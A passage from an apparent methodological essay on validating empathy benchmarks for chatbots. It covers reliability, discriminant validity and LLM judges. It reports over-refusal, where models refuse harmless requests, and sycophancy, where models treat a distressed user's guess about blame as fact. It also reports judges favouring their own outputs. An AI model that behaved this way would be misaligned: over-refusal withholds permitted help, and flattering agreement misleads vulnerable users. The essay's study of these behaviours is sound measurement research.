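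Paraphrases have much the same weakness. Suppose that 30% of the variance in an item reflects the trait, 50% reflects something specific to the item, such as its care-home setting, and 20% is random. Combining nine such items with different settings gives a score in which the trait accounts for 79% of the variance. Nine paraphrases of one item all share the same setting, so only the random part shrinks, and the trait's share rises from 30% to 36%. The paraphrases' alpha is still .97, because they correlate with one another at .8. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* advises treating any alpha above .90 with suspicion for this reason, and *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* proposes a correction for overlapping items.

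A benchmark gains more from new situations and formats than from rewording existing items. All five of Contreras's factors had alphas of at least .93, but the models' ranking on the direct statements was unrelated to their ranking on multiple-choice scenarios meant to capture the same tendencies.

Another way to get more respondents is to have models answer as different people. The differences between these personas are more stable. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, openness scores for the same persona correlated at .61 between sessions. But such a sample shows how models portray people, and the answers can be too consistent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees. The models used a narrower range of answers than the employees did and distinguished less clearly between subscales that the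 employees' answers separated. This consistency can raise alpha without the items being any better.

Benchmarks that rate replies offer thousands of cases if researchers count each reply as one. This is legitimate, but it shows how traits are related across replies, and a benchmark that ranks models needs evidence about how they are related across models. The two relationships could have opposite signs. Questions may crowd out sympathy within a short reply, as Ha and colleagues' steering experiment suggested, but the models that ask the best questions could also be the most sympathetic.

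### Items that reflect a trait and items that make up an index

Alpha and the factor model assume that the items are reflective, meaning that a change in the trait would change the responses to all of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* compares reflective measures to a set of mediocre thermometers, whose readings rise and fall together because temperature causes them all. In a formative measure, the items make up an index. An economic index, for instance, summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause their success.

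An index doesn't need a high alpha. Sijtsma and Pfadt give the deliberately silly example of adding up shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The total would be highly repeatable, but its alpha would be close to zero because the three are barely correlated. A more realistic example is the EQ-5D, a health questionnaire that *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* uses as its example of a measure with several dimensions. A person can be in severe pain and still walk well, so a summary of their health should count both pain and mobility.

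Statistics alone can't settle which kind of measure a team has. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (2026) treats the arrows in a factor diagram as hypotheses about causes. It helps to ask whether a change in the trait would change the score on every item. A chatbot that became warmer should do better on all five questions about warmth, so these are plausibly reflective. But it wouldn't necessarily get better at identifying feelings or stop giving unwanted advice, so a total that combines all three is easier to defend as an index. The Perth total and EMPA's final score are also easier to defend as indexes.

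The difference affects how a team can change its benchmark. Dropping one of five warmth questions mostly just makes the score somewhat less reliable, while dropping unwanted advice from the index changes what it measures. The team also has to justify the index's weights, ideally with evidence from the people who receive the replies. And the index can't be used to explain its own parts. If a model's empathy index rises because its replies have become warmer, it makes no sense to say that the replies are warmer because the model has more empathy.

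## Testing whether the components are really distinct

Components with their own items and scores may still measure the same thing. If raters give high marks for "perspective-taking" and "concern" to the same replies, the two scores are redundant. Benchmarks can also use one name for different things, as may be the case when two of them report "empathy" but rank the same chatbots in unrelated orders.

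Giving the same score two names is a jangle fallacy, and giving two different scores the same name is a jingle fallacy. *Overarching Principles for the Organization of Socioemotional Constructs* argues that both have held back research on emotions and social skills, mainly because of gaps between how researchers define a construct and how they measure it. Researchers can't detect either mistake from a careful definition alone, so they also have to look at how the scores relate to one another.

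### Two traits and two methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check for both problems, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure at least two traits, each with at least two methods, and correlate all the results. They need a second method because using the same method can itself make scores agree. A rater who likes long replies will tend to rate them highly for both warmth and accuracy, so the two ratings will correlate even if the traits are unrelated.

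Suppose a team measures warmth and the ability to read feelings in a large number of chatbots. One method is a panel that rates the chatbots' replies. The other is a multiple-choice test, in which the chatbot picks the warmest of four replies or a speaker's most likely feeling. These are invented results:

| | Warmth, panel | Reading feelings, panel | Warmth, test | Reading feelings, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
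| Warmth, panel | (.86) | | | |
| Reading feelings, panel | .57 | (.84) | | |
| Warmth, test | .46 | .17 | (.85) | |
| Reading feelings, test | .20 | .44 | .55 | (.83) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. They are all high, so noise can't explain much of what follows.

Panel and test scores correlate moderately for warmth (.46) and for reading feelings (.44). These correlations are convergent evidence. They meet Campbell and Fiske's first requirement because they are clearly above zero, and the next because they exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods (.20 and .17).

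They fail the last one, which compares the same figures with the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Warmth and reading feelings correlate at .57 within the panel and at .55 within the test. A chatbot's panel score for warmth therefore predicts its panel score for reading feelings better than it predicts its test score for warmth.

The matrix also gives a rough estimate of the correlation between the traits themselves. This estimate assumes that each score is the sum of a trait, a method effect and noise, and that the two methods have nothing in common. In that case, .46 depends only on how strongly the two measures reflect warmth, while .20 depends on similar strengths multiplied by the correlation between the traits. Dividing .20 by .46, or .17 by .44, gives a correlation of about .4. A team with only the panel would have found a correlation of .57, or .67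 after correcting for unreliability, and might have merged two fairly distinct traits.

If the two "warmth" scores measured different things (a jingle fallacy), the .46 would be close to zero. If differently named components measured the same thing (a jangle fallacy), the .20 and .17 would be about as high as the .46 and .44.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied these requirements to language models playing users with set personalities, measuring six facets of personality in three ways each. Measures of the same facet correlated at .73 on average, and the correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of 360 tests. But only 68% of the tests met all three requirements. On two further datasets, respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity did worst.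 Personality psychologists usually group these two under openness, so they were likely to be hard to separate.

Low correlations between traits can also be misleading evidence that the traits are distinct. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automated tools that infer traits from text and concluded that neither systematically confused different traits, because scores for different traits correlated only weakly. But the two tools' scores for the same trait also correlated weakly, at .06 on average, and random scores would produce much the same pattern.

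Small samples are another problem when the cases are language models. Contreras compared the factors from the 300-item chatbot questionnaire with a standard personality inventory across 25 models. With so few models, an observed correlation of .40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to .7, so it is hard to show that one correlation is higher than another. Both instruments also relied on self-report, so the comparison effectively used only one method.

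### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Suppose the woman whose father has moved into a care home adds that her brother stayed away on moving day because he doesn't care about their father. A chatbot could say that it makes sense she felt alone that day. It could ask whether her brother found the move too painful to watch. Or it could write, "He clearly doesn't care about your dad." All three replies are supportive in some sense, but the last treats her guess about her brother as a fact.

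In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether behaviours like these are separate. Working with a clinical psychologist, they defined nine of them. They then took 2,991 posts from Reddit forums for venting and seeking advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each post three times: without instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored each behaviour from 1 to 4 for strength, or 0 if it was absent. The researchers averaged the two judges' scores for the 8,930 replies that both rated successfully.

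A factor analysis sorted the nine behaviours into three groups:

| Factor | Behaviour | What the reply does | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Regulatory containment | Calms acute distress | .84 |
| Soothe | Emotional validation | Treats the person's feelings as understandable | .76 |
| Soothe | Esteem support | Affirms the person's worth or competence | .74 |
| Reframe | Psychoeducation | Explains or normalises the reaction | .89 |
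| Reframe | Cognitive reappraisal | Offers another interpretation | .77 |
| Reframe | Moral discordance | Disputes the person's view of who is to blame | .49 |
| Endorse | Appraisal endorsement | Treats the person's guess about motives or outcomes as fact | .82 |
| Endorse | Moral concordance | Agrees about who is to blame | .82 |
| Endorse | Emotional amplification | Raises the emotional intensity | .60 |

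Moral discordance fits least neatly, because it also loads on Soothe at .35. This makes sense when people blame themselves, since telling them "You didn't do anything wrong here" both disputes their judgement and comforts them.

Endorse was almost unrelated to the other two factors, with correlations of .04 with Soothe and −.10 with Reframe. Soothe and Reframe correlated at .31. Endorse and Reframe can be nearly uncorrelated, even though they sound like opposites, because a reply can do both, for instance by agreeing that the brother let her down and then suggesting that he couldn't face the day.

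The friend and therapist instructions changed the three factors in different ways. The figures are differences from the replies written without instructions, in standard deviations:

| | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both personas were more soothing, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. The friend's replies stated a guess as fact more often than the therapist's (by 13 percentage points) and agreed about blame more often (by 7 points), but there was no reliable difference in emotional amplification. When Chi and colleagues adjusted for length, the gap in Endorse between friend and therapist grew to 0.43 standard deviations and the gap in Soothe was no longer reliable. In earlier runs with GPT-5.3 and differently worded instructions, the differences in the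 three Endorse behaviours had the same directions but varied in size.

Some of the separation comes from the rubric, which defines emotional validation as staying neutral on the facts and cognitive reappraisal as avoiding any endorsement of blame. The judges therefore had instructions to keep these behaviours apart from endorsement. Oddly, the rubric gives "You're probably overreacting a bit" as an example of a 1 for emotional validation, while a reply that ignores the person's feelings altogether gets a 0. Because one model wrote all the replies, the same three factors may not separate one model from another.

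### What a single empathy score would have hidden

A team that averaged the three factors would put the friend at +0.16 standard deviations and the therapist at +0.20, and might conclude that the two personas were about equally supportive. If the team counted endorsement against a reply, the friend would fall to +0.02 and the therapist would rise to +0.27. Someone who saw only the average couldn't tell which way the team had scored endorsement.

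The difference also did not show up in ordinary readers' overall ratings. Chi and colleagues had 94 US adults each read one post and its three replies, without telling them which persona had produced which reply. On a scale from 0 to 4, average helpfulness was 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat averages less than half a point apart as equivalent. That margin is generous, but the observed gap was only 0.09 points.

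The lay raters also had trouble spotting endorsement when asked to look for it. Two clinically trained annotators agreed on 30 instances of an Endorse behaviour, and a majority of the lay raters detected 18 of them (60%). With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. Lay raters detected 86% of the confirmed Soothe behaviours and 67% of the Reframe ones. The annotators often disagreed about endorsement, so the 30 instances they agreed on were probably among the more obvious ones.

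Unwarranted endorsement is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them instead of informing them. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people across three studies read conversations and rated the chatbot. People who saw a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to see it as more empathetic, so a chatbot could improve its score for perceived empathy by agreeing with users more. This finding is compatible with the near-zero correlation between Soothe and Endorse, because the judges who rated Soothe and Endorse were rating specific behaviours, whereas Rehani and colleagues asked people for their impressions.

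Agreement is sometimes justified. If the brother had promised to help and then gone fishing, telling the woman that he let her down would be fair, and refusing to say so might feel cold. Chi and colleagues make a similar point and treat the problem as one of calibration. With a separate score for endorsement, a team can at least see which replies to check against the facts in the user's message.

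### Do benchmarks for the same concept agree?

The same questions apply to whole benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, published in September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped benchmarks that claim to measure similar things under one concept, then correlated the models' rankings. They left out four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which the rankings depended on how models formatted their answers. None of the remaining 48 measures empathy, but some cover bias, ethics and sycophancy.

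Bias benchmarks often ranked models differently, and many correlations between benchmarks were near or below zero. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for gender bias from different benchmarks. The invented matrix shows the same pattern, with measures agreeing more when they shared a method than when they shared a trait.

BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, seems to measure reasoning to a large extent. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Ignoring sign, BBQ accuracy correlated .15 more strongly on average with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the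 only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

The results for ethics and sycophancy are harder to interpret. The ethics benchmarks correlated more strongly with tests of general capabilities than with each other, but there were only two, and one tested knowledge of ethics while the other examined moral beliefs. The study included only one sycophancy benchmark, so it can't show whether different sycophancy benchmarks agree. It grouped that benchmark under "unsafe behaviour" with a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, and few people would expect those two to rank models alike.

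Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Reasoning benchmarks ranked models similarly, and so did knowledge benchmarks, but a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark agreed about as well as two of the same kind. Desai and colleagues also predicted models' answers to individual questions, first assuming that one ability lay behind a pair of benchmarks and then that each benchmark had its own. They scored the predictions on a scale where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Assuming separate abilities raised the score by an average of only .011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, compared with .016 for two reasoning benchmarks. By this test, treating reasoning and knowledge as distinct abilities looks like a jangle fallacy.

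Refusal and over-refusal were easier to tell apart. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones, so they scored well on refusal benchmarks and badly on over-refusal benchmarks. A single tendency to refuse could explain both results, but the scores still mean different things in practice.

Desai and colleagues also conclude that a shared scoring format predicts agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept does. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the coefficient was .275 for format and .138 for concept. When they defined format only as whether a language model judged the answers, the coefficient for format rose to .526 and the effect of concept disappeared. But nearly all the refusal benchmarks used such judges and the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks didn't, so the regression can't cleanly separate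 the effect of the judge from that of the concept being tested. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests, which is better evidence of a format effect but only a single case.

### What authors of text-based measures check

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, audited 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed ways of measuring social concepts from text. They recorded whether each paper reported different kinds of evidence:

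| Evidence | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability or stability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Convergent | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Discriminant | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Predictive | 1 | 3 | 13 |

In Li and colleagues' audit, most papers showed that their scores were consistent, but none fully ruled out that the scores reflected something else, such as topic or writing style. The audit used a small sample and counted only what the papers reported, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that independent double-coding would make it more reliable. They also warn that two measures of "bias" may measure different things under one label. They call this a jangle fallacy, but the usual term is jingle fallacy.

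Their own demonstration shows why discriminant evidence is difficult to produce. They built an automatic measure of gratitude and checked how much of its variation they could predict from features that were supposed to be irrelevant. Length and punctuation explained about 2%, but topic explained 78%. The 78% overstates the problem because the topic features came from the words in each text, including expressions of gratitude such as "thanks", so some of what they captured was gratitude itself. An empathy benchmark would face the same difficulty with length, because a reply that explores someone's situation usually needs more words than one that doesn't.

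### The case against ever finer scores

Separate scores can be as revealing as Chi and colleagues' were, but dividing them further can make them redundant. The Perth Empathy Scale's factors for recognising positive and negative emotions were nearly identical, so reporting both would have added almost no information.

Splitting also leaves fewer items for each score, which makes it less reliable. Comparisons between sub-scores suffer even more. For two sub-scores with equal variances, a mean reliability of $\bar{\rho}$ and a correlation of $r$, the reliability of the difference between them is

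$$\frac{\bar{\rho} - r}{1 - r}.$$

If two five-item scores each have a reliability of .68 and correlate at .5, the difference between them has a reliability of only .36. A claim that a chatbot is "warmer than it is perceptive" would then mostly reflect measurement error. If the two scores were uncorrelated, the reliability of the difference would be .68. Separate scores are therefore most useful when the components are nearly independent, as Soothe and Endorse were.

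Long lists of criteria may also make the ratings worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring rubrics for language models, says that judges may ignore anything that isn't on the list, and that each added criterion creates more ways for the criteria to interfere with one another. For example, a judge who has just marked a reply down for giving advice might also lower its score for warmth.

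Sub-scores can correlate highly even when they measure different things. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that raw scores for different traits of the same essay had average correlations of .48 to .79, depending on the judge. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, and once the analysis allowed for this, the average correlation was .264. A team that merges two correlated components without checking may therefore lose a real distinction.

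### Model size as a hidden factor

A general factor behind many different scores might have little to do with the trait the scores are named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. The logarithm of a model's parameter count explained 47% of the variation in this factor, so Kearns regards it largely as a stand-in for size.

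Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. For capability $k$ in model $j$, which has $n_j$ parameters, it assumes that

$$c_{kj} = w_k \log n_j + \epsilon_{kj}.$$

The weight $w_k$ is how much the capability grows with size, and $\epsilon_{kj}$ is how far the model is above or below what its size predicts. A second set of equations links the capabilities to the task scores, allowing for measurement error. Kearns also rescaled accuracy to stretch out differences near guessing level and near 100%. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance.

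The dominant factor probably disappeared mainly because of the rescaling, though Kearns credits the inclusion of size. A version with the rescaling and without size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size did improve two measures of fit that penalise complexity. The structured model also predicted tasks left out of the analysis with a lower average error than a rival method, 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Kearns used only exploratory analysis and one collection of multiple-choice tasks, so these factors aren't an established list of language models' abilities.

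The warning about size still applies to social benchmarks. If larger models identify feelings better and also write warmer replies, the two scores will correlate across a leaderboard even if neither ability depends on the other. Size explained some, but far from all, of the agreement between Kearns's tasks, whose average correlation fell from .64 to .48 after adjusting for it. A team can check for this effect by comparing models of similar size or by adjusting for a test of general ability. Scores on the original EQ-Bench closely tracked academic knowledge, so little of their variation would remain after adjusting for general ability. But working out why someone feels guilty takes reasoning, so removing everything that empathy scores share with reasoning would also remove part of cognitive empathy.

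### When a total score is defensible

A total score makes sense as a measure of one trait if its components rise and fall together across the models being compared, for reasons other than model size or a shared method, and if the general factor accounts for most of the variation in the total. Rehani and colleagues' scale partly meets these conditions. Its three facets, uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, correlated at between .27 and .62, and the researchers interpret them as parts of an overall tendency towards sycophancy. Some of that correlation probably comes from the test conversations, because the chatbots were told either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. A total for Chi and colleagues' three factors would be much harder to defend as a measure of one trait, because a rough calculation from the correlations between the three scores gives an alpha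 of only about .26.

A total can also be defensible as an index. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition. Doctors can use the total because each sign has a clear good and bad direction. Endorsement has no such direction, so an empathy index should penalise it only when it is unwarranted. Judges would need enough information to recognise those cases.

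Adding up the parts also assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. That is wrong when one part depends on another. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* identifies this problem in rubrics that sum their criteria. A warm reply that consoles the woman for her father's death, when he has only moved into a care home, shouldn't earn full marks for warmth. The team could withhold credit for warmth whenever a reply misreads the situation, or set a minimum score for each component. It should also publish the components beside the total, since a bereavement charity choosing between two chatbots with the same total would want to know if one tends to agree with whatever its users believe.

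## Who rates the replies

Free-text replies, unlike multiple-choice answers, are scored by a rater rather than an answer key, so the rater is part of the instrument. Benchmark teams usually choose among trained experts, crowdworkers hired online, and language models (LLM judges). These groups often disagree about the same text. Teams measure the disagreement by having several raters grade the same replies.

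### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of identical grades can be very misleading. Suppose two raters each mark 5 of 100 replies as dismissive but never pick the same one. They still agree on the 90 replies that neither of them marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of identical grades, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater had kept their own mix of grades but assigned them at random. For these two raters $p_e$ is .905, so kappa is −.05, meaning they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

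On a scale with more than two grades, near misses should count for something. Suppose two raters grade 100 replies for interpretation on EPITOME's scale from 0 to 2:

| | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 0 | 50 | 6 | 4 | 60 |
| A gives 1 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| A gives 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

They give identical grades to 68 of the 100 replies and would match on 44 by chance, so kappa is .24/.56, or .43. Weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades. The 24 replies graded one point apart add 1 each and the 8 graded two points apart add 4 each, for a total penalty of 56. Random grading would give a total of 128, so weighted kappa is 1 − 56/128, or .56.

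Krippendorff's alpha also divides observed disagreement by chance disagreement and subtracts the result from 1, but it works with any number of raters and pools all their grades to estimate chance disagreement. With squared distances, alpha is also .56 here. Neither statistic shows that the raters are right, since they may share a bias.

### Experts, crowdworkers and models on the same conversations

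The most detailed comparison of empathy raters is by Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Several of them also worked on the experiment described earlier, in which 968 people comforted a language model. Kumar and colleagues (2026) later published the comparison in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but the detailed figures here come from the 2025 version.

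The study used 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one person describes a problem and another tries to be supportive. Each dataset has its own rating scheme, and together the schemes have 21 sub-components. Empathetic Dialogues has three, which are empathy, relevance and fluency. EPITOME has its three mechanisms. Perceived Empathy has nine, mostly about whether the reply would make someone feel, for example, understood, validated or cared for. Lend an Ear has six, including whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice or dismissed the other person's emotions. Three experts and three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) each rated every conversation on all the sub-components for its dataset. The crowd ratings came mostly from the original studies.

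The median weighted kappa between pairs of experts was .58. Between Gemini and the experts' median rating it was .60, and between the crowd and the experts' median rating it was .33. The sub-components varied a lot:

| Sub-component | Between experts | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | .77 | .74 | .34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | .76 | .76 | .51 |
| Encouraging elaboration | .69 | .86 | .43 |
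| Unsolicited advice | .69 | .66 | .33 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | .53 | .64 | .70 |
| Empathy (Empathetic Dialogues) | .53 | .35 | .15 |
| Dismissing emotions | .49 | .17 | .12 |
| Demonstrating understanding | .43 | .59 | .14 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | .29 | .59 | .37 |

Gemini is close to expert level but probably a little below it, and far ahead of the crowd. Its .60 is its agreement with the median of three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than one person's rating and so easier to agree with. By a rough calculation, a fourth expert as consistent as the other three would agree with that median at about .68.

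Gemini also had advantages that the crowd lacked. Its prompt included a long guide to empathic communication, with worked examples on open questions and unsolicited advice. It also included three conversations that the experts had already scored. The experts were three of the study's authors, and one of them had trained with another, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared school of thought. But instruction alone doesn't explain the gap, since EPITOME's crowdworkers had up to an hour of training and agreed with the experts less than Gemini did on two of its three mechanisms.

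Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 sub-components. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but the other three saw it as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration and demonstrating understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding, but no two experts disagreed in this way.

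### Reliable labels and important ones

Experts agreed most about observable behaviour, such as asking a question or giving advice, and less about whether a reply showed understanding. A team that keeps only its most reliable labels would therefore discard the labels for understanding, which is central to cognitive empathy.

Even a visible behaviour, such as asking a question, can have little to do with empathy. One supporter in the EPITOME data asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts rated this a weak exploration because it was superficial and put the work of support back on the person asking for help, but the crowdworker gave it the top grade. A benchmark that only counted questions would be highly reliable, but it would also overrate this reply.

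Rewriting the inferred labels in terms of behaviour is of limited help. Lend an Ear asks whether the supporter used paraphrasing to demonstrate understanding, which sounds observable, but the experts' kappa was only .43. Better training might raise it. Kumar and colleagues deliberately gave the experts little preparation, and they cite research in which trained annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of .73 on a related scheme. The low figure for interpretations also seems to reflect one expert reading the question differently, rather than all three guessing. Two of the experts agreed at .62, while the third agreed with them at only .26 and .29.

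High agreement on several labels doesn't show that raters can tell them apart. The researchers checked this with the variance inflation factor,

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variation in one label that the scheme's other labels predict. A value above 10 means that they predict more than 90% of it. The experts' ratings exceeded 10 for all three sub-components of Empathetic Dialogues and for eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy. The experts were barely separating "validated" from "affirmed" or "accepted".

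The result for Empathetic Dialogues is surprising, because fluency and empathy should be easy to separate. The calculation is worth rechecking with the public data, since a VIF computed without an intercept can be very high for any ratings well above zero.

The experts also agreed little with the people who had received the replies. For the six Perceived Empathy questions on which recipients had given ratings, the experts' median kappa with them was .11, compared with .33 for the crowd. Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowdworkers both inflate their ratings out of politeness, which would raise kappa even if they disagreed about which replies were better. Comparing how the two groups rank the replies would test this.

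### What people prefer

Asking people which reply they prefer avoids some of these problems, but a preference can be for the text or for its source. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) separated the two in four studies.

In three of them, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They chose between decks of cards labelled "HUMAN" and "AI", then read and rated a reply that really came from that source. Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies in the first two studies. The next study used highly rated human replies, some by trained crisis responders. In the last study, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. Later they received replies to up to two of these situations,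 one from each source they had chosen.

| Study | Participants | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined situations | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 for overall quality |
| 2. Imagined situations | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 for empathy, 0.84 for feeling heard |
| 3. Selected human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 for empathy, 0.21 for feeling heard |
| 4. Participants' own situations | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 for both |

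Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox. The two results are less contradictory than the name suggests, because participants chose which source they wanted to hear from before seeing the reply, and rated the text after reading it. The preference for humans was also mild, and about a quarter of the participants in the first and last studies chose AI most of the time. People picked the source for each situation, so the human and AI replies they rated were often about different kinds of trouble, which weakens the comparison of ratings.

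In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that people may accept less polished empathy from someone who knows them well. The studies can't test this, because all the human replies came from strangers. Wenger adds that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available, but a forced choice between a human and an AI leaves out that situation.

The size of AI's lead varied with the humans it was compared with. It was more than 0.8 points against research assistants and about 0.2 against the selected replies, although the situations differed too. The selected replies came from *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), whose 556 participants judged replies to other people's experiences and rated AI as more compassionate than crisis responders. A headline that AI is "more empathic than humans"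 should therefore specify which humans and who judged them.

High ratings are good evidence that readers find a model's text empathic, but poor evidence about the process that produced it. In all four of Wenger and colleagues' studies, participants rated the AI as putting more effort into its replies than the humans did, even though they knew which replies came from the AI. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or taken length and polish as signs of effort. Either way, a model can score highly on an attribute it doesn't have in the ordinary sense. A high score for "cares about me" could arise the same way.

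Readers' beliefs about who wrote a reply affect their ratings of some components of empathy more than others. In an experiment described by Harvard, readers gave AI-written replies that emphasised understanding almost the same ratings whether the replies were labelled as human or AI. Replies that emphasised shared feeling or a wish to help seemed more empathic when labelled as human. A benchmark that hides the source will therefore tend to overstate how empathic a chatbot's expressions of concern seem to users who know it is a chatbot.

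### The case for LLM judges

The obvious argument for using models as judges is that they cost less than human raters. In Chi and colleagues' study of soothing, reframing and endorsing, two model judges produced about 160,000 ratings, while the two clinically trained annotators coded 60 replies.

The judges did well on those 60 replies, with weighted kappas of .63 to .72 with the annotators' average across the three factors, compared with only .41 to .53 for the average lay rating. Lay raters also hardly agreed with one another, particularly about endorsement, which they often missed. GPT-5.6 wrote these replies, so the result extends Kumar and colleagues' findings on human-written replies to the kind of text that benchmarks score.

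*HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and models on the same emotional support conversations, reports similar results for preferences. Judges from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families picked the same reply as a human rater in 78.7% of comparisons, while two human raters agreed with each other in 79.5%. Some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose model came second on the leaderboard, but that has little bearing on these agreement figures.

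A judge can also be useful for ranking when its absolute scores are unreliable. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that four judges ranked models fairly consistently on affective attributes but disagreed substantially about the scores. A team could then report that one chatbot outranks another, but not that a chatbot has passed a fixed standard of empathy.

### Errors that judges share

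The main argument against LLM judges is that they tend to make the same mistakes. In *HEART*, they agreed with one another in 85.9% of comparisons, more often than they agreed with people. This may be partly because the judges had a rubric and the human raters didn't. But where the human raters had no clear consensus, agreement between judges and people fell to 61.3%, and the judges tended to prefer warm replies that could have fitted any conversation. For the woman whose father has moved into a care home, such a judge might prefer "I'm so sorry, that sounds really tough" to a reply that mentions the old house.

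Chi and colleagues' two judges also agreed with each other (.75 to .78) more than with the experts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors with a different kind of automated judge, and that more expensive versions didn't solve the problem.

Adding judges therefore helps less than it should. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the panel is worth

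$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent votes. The correlation was .391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On another dataset the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member alone 84.2%.

Kohli didn't test empathy, and the correlation could be higher or lower for that trait. But the result shows why agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right, since Krippendorff's alpha rises when judges make the same errors, just as it does when they are all correct.

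For a benchmark, the most damaging shared error would be one that favours certain models. Earlier studies found that judges prefer their own outputs, but Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may just be bad at judging questions it can't answer. They compared how each judge voted on its own answers with how it voted on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in the earlier findings remained statistically significant, though these accounted for 89.6% of the total measured self-preference. The bias therefore seems less widespread than researchers thought, but most of it remained after the correction. This method requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is much harder to establish for a comforting reply.

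Judges may also be less reliable when they rate models as capable as themselves. *EmplifAI* (2026), a dataset of Japanese medical conversations, used Gemini as a judge. Gemini's ratings largely agreed with human ratings for smaller models, but not for GPT. The researchers recommend choosing a judge more capable than the models it rates, but no such judge exists for the best model on a leaderboard.

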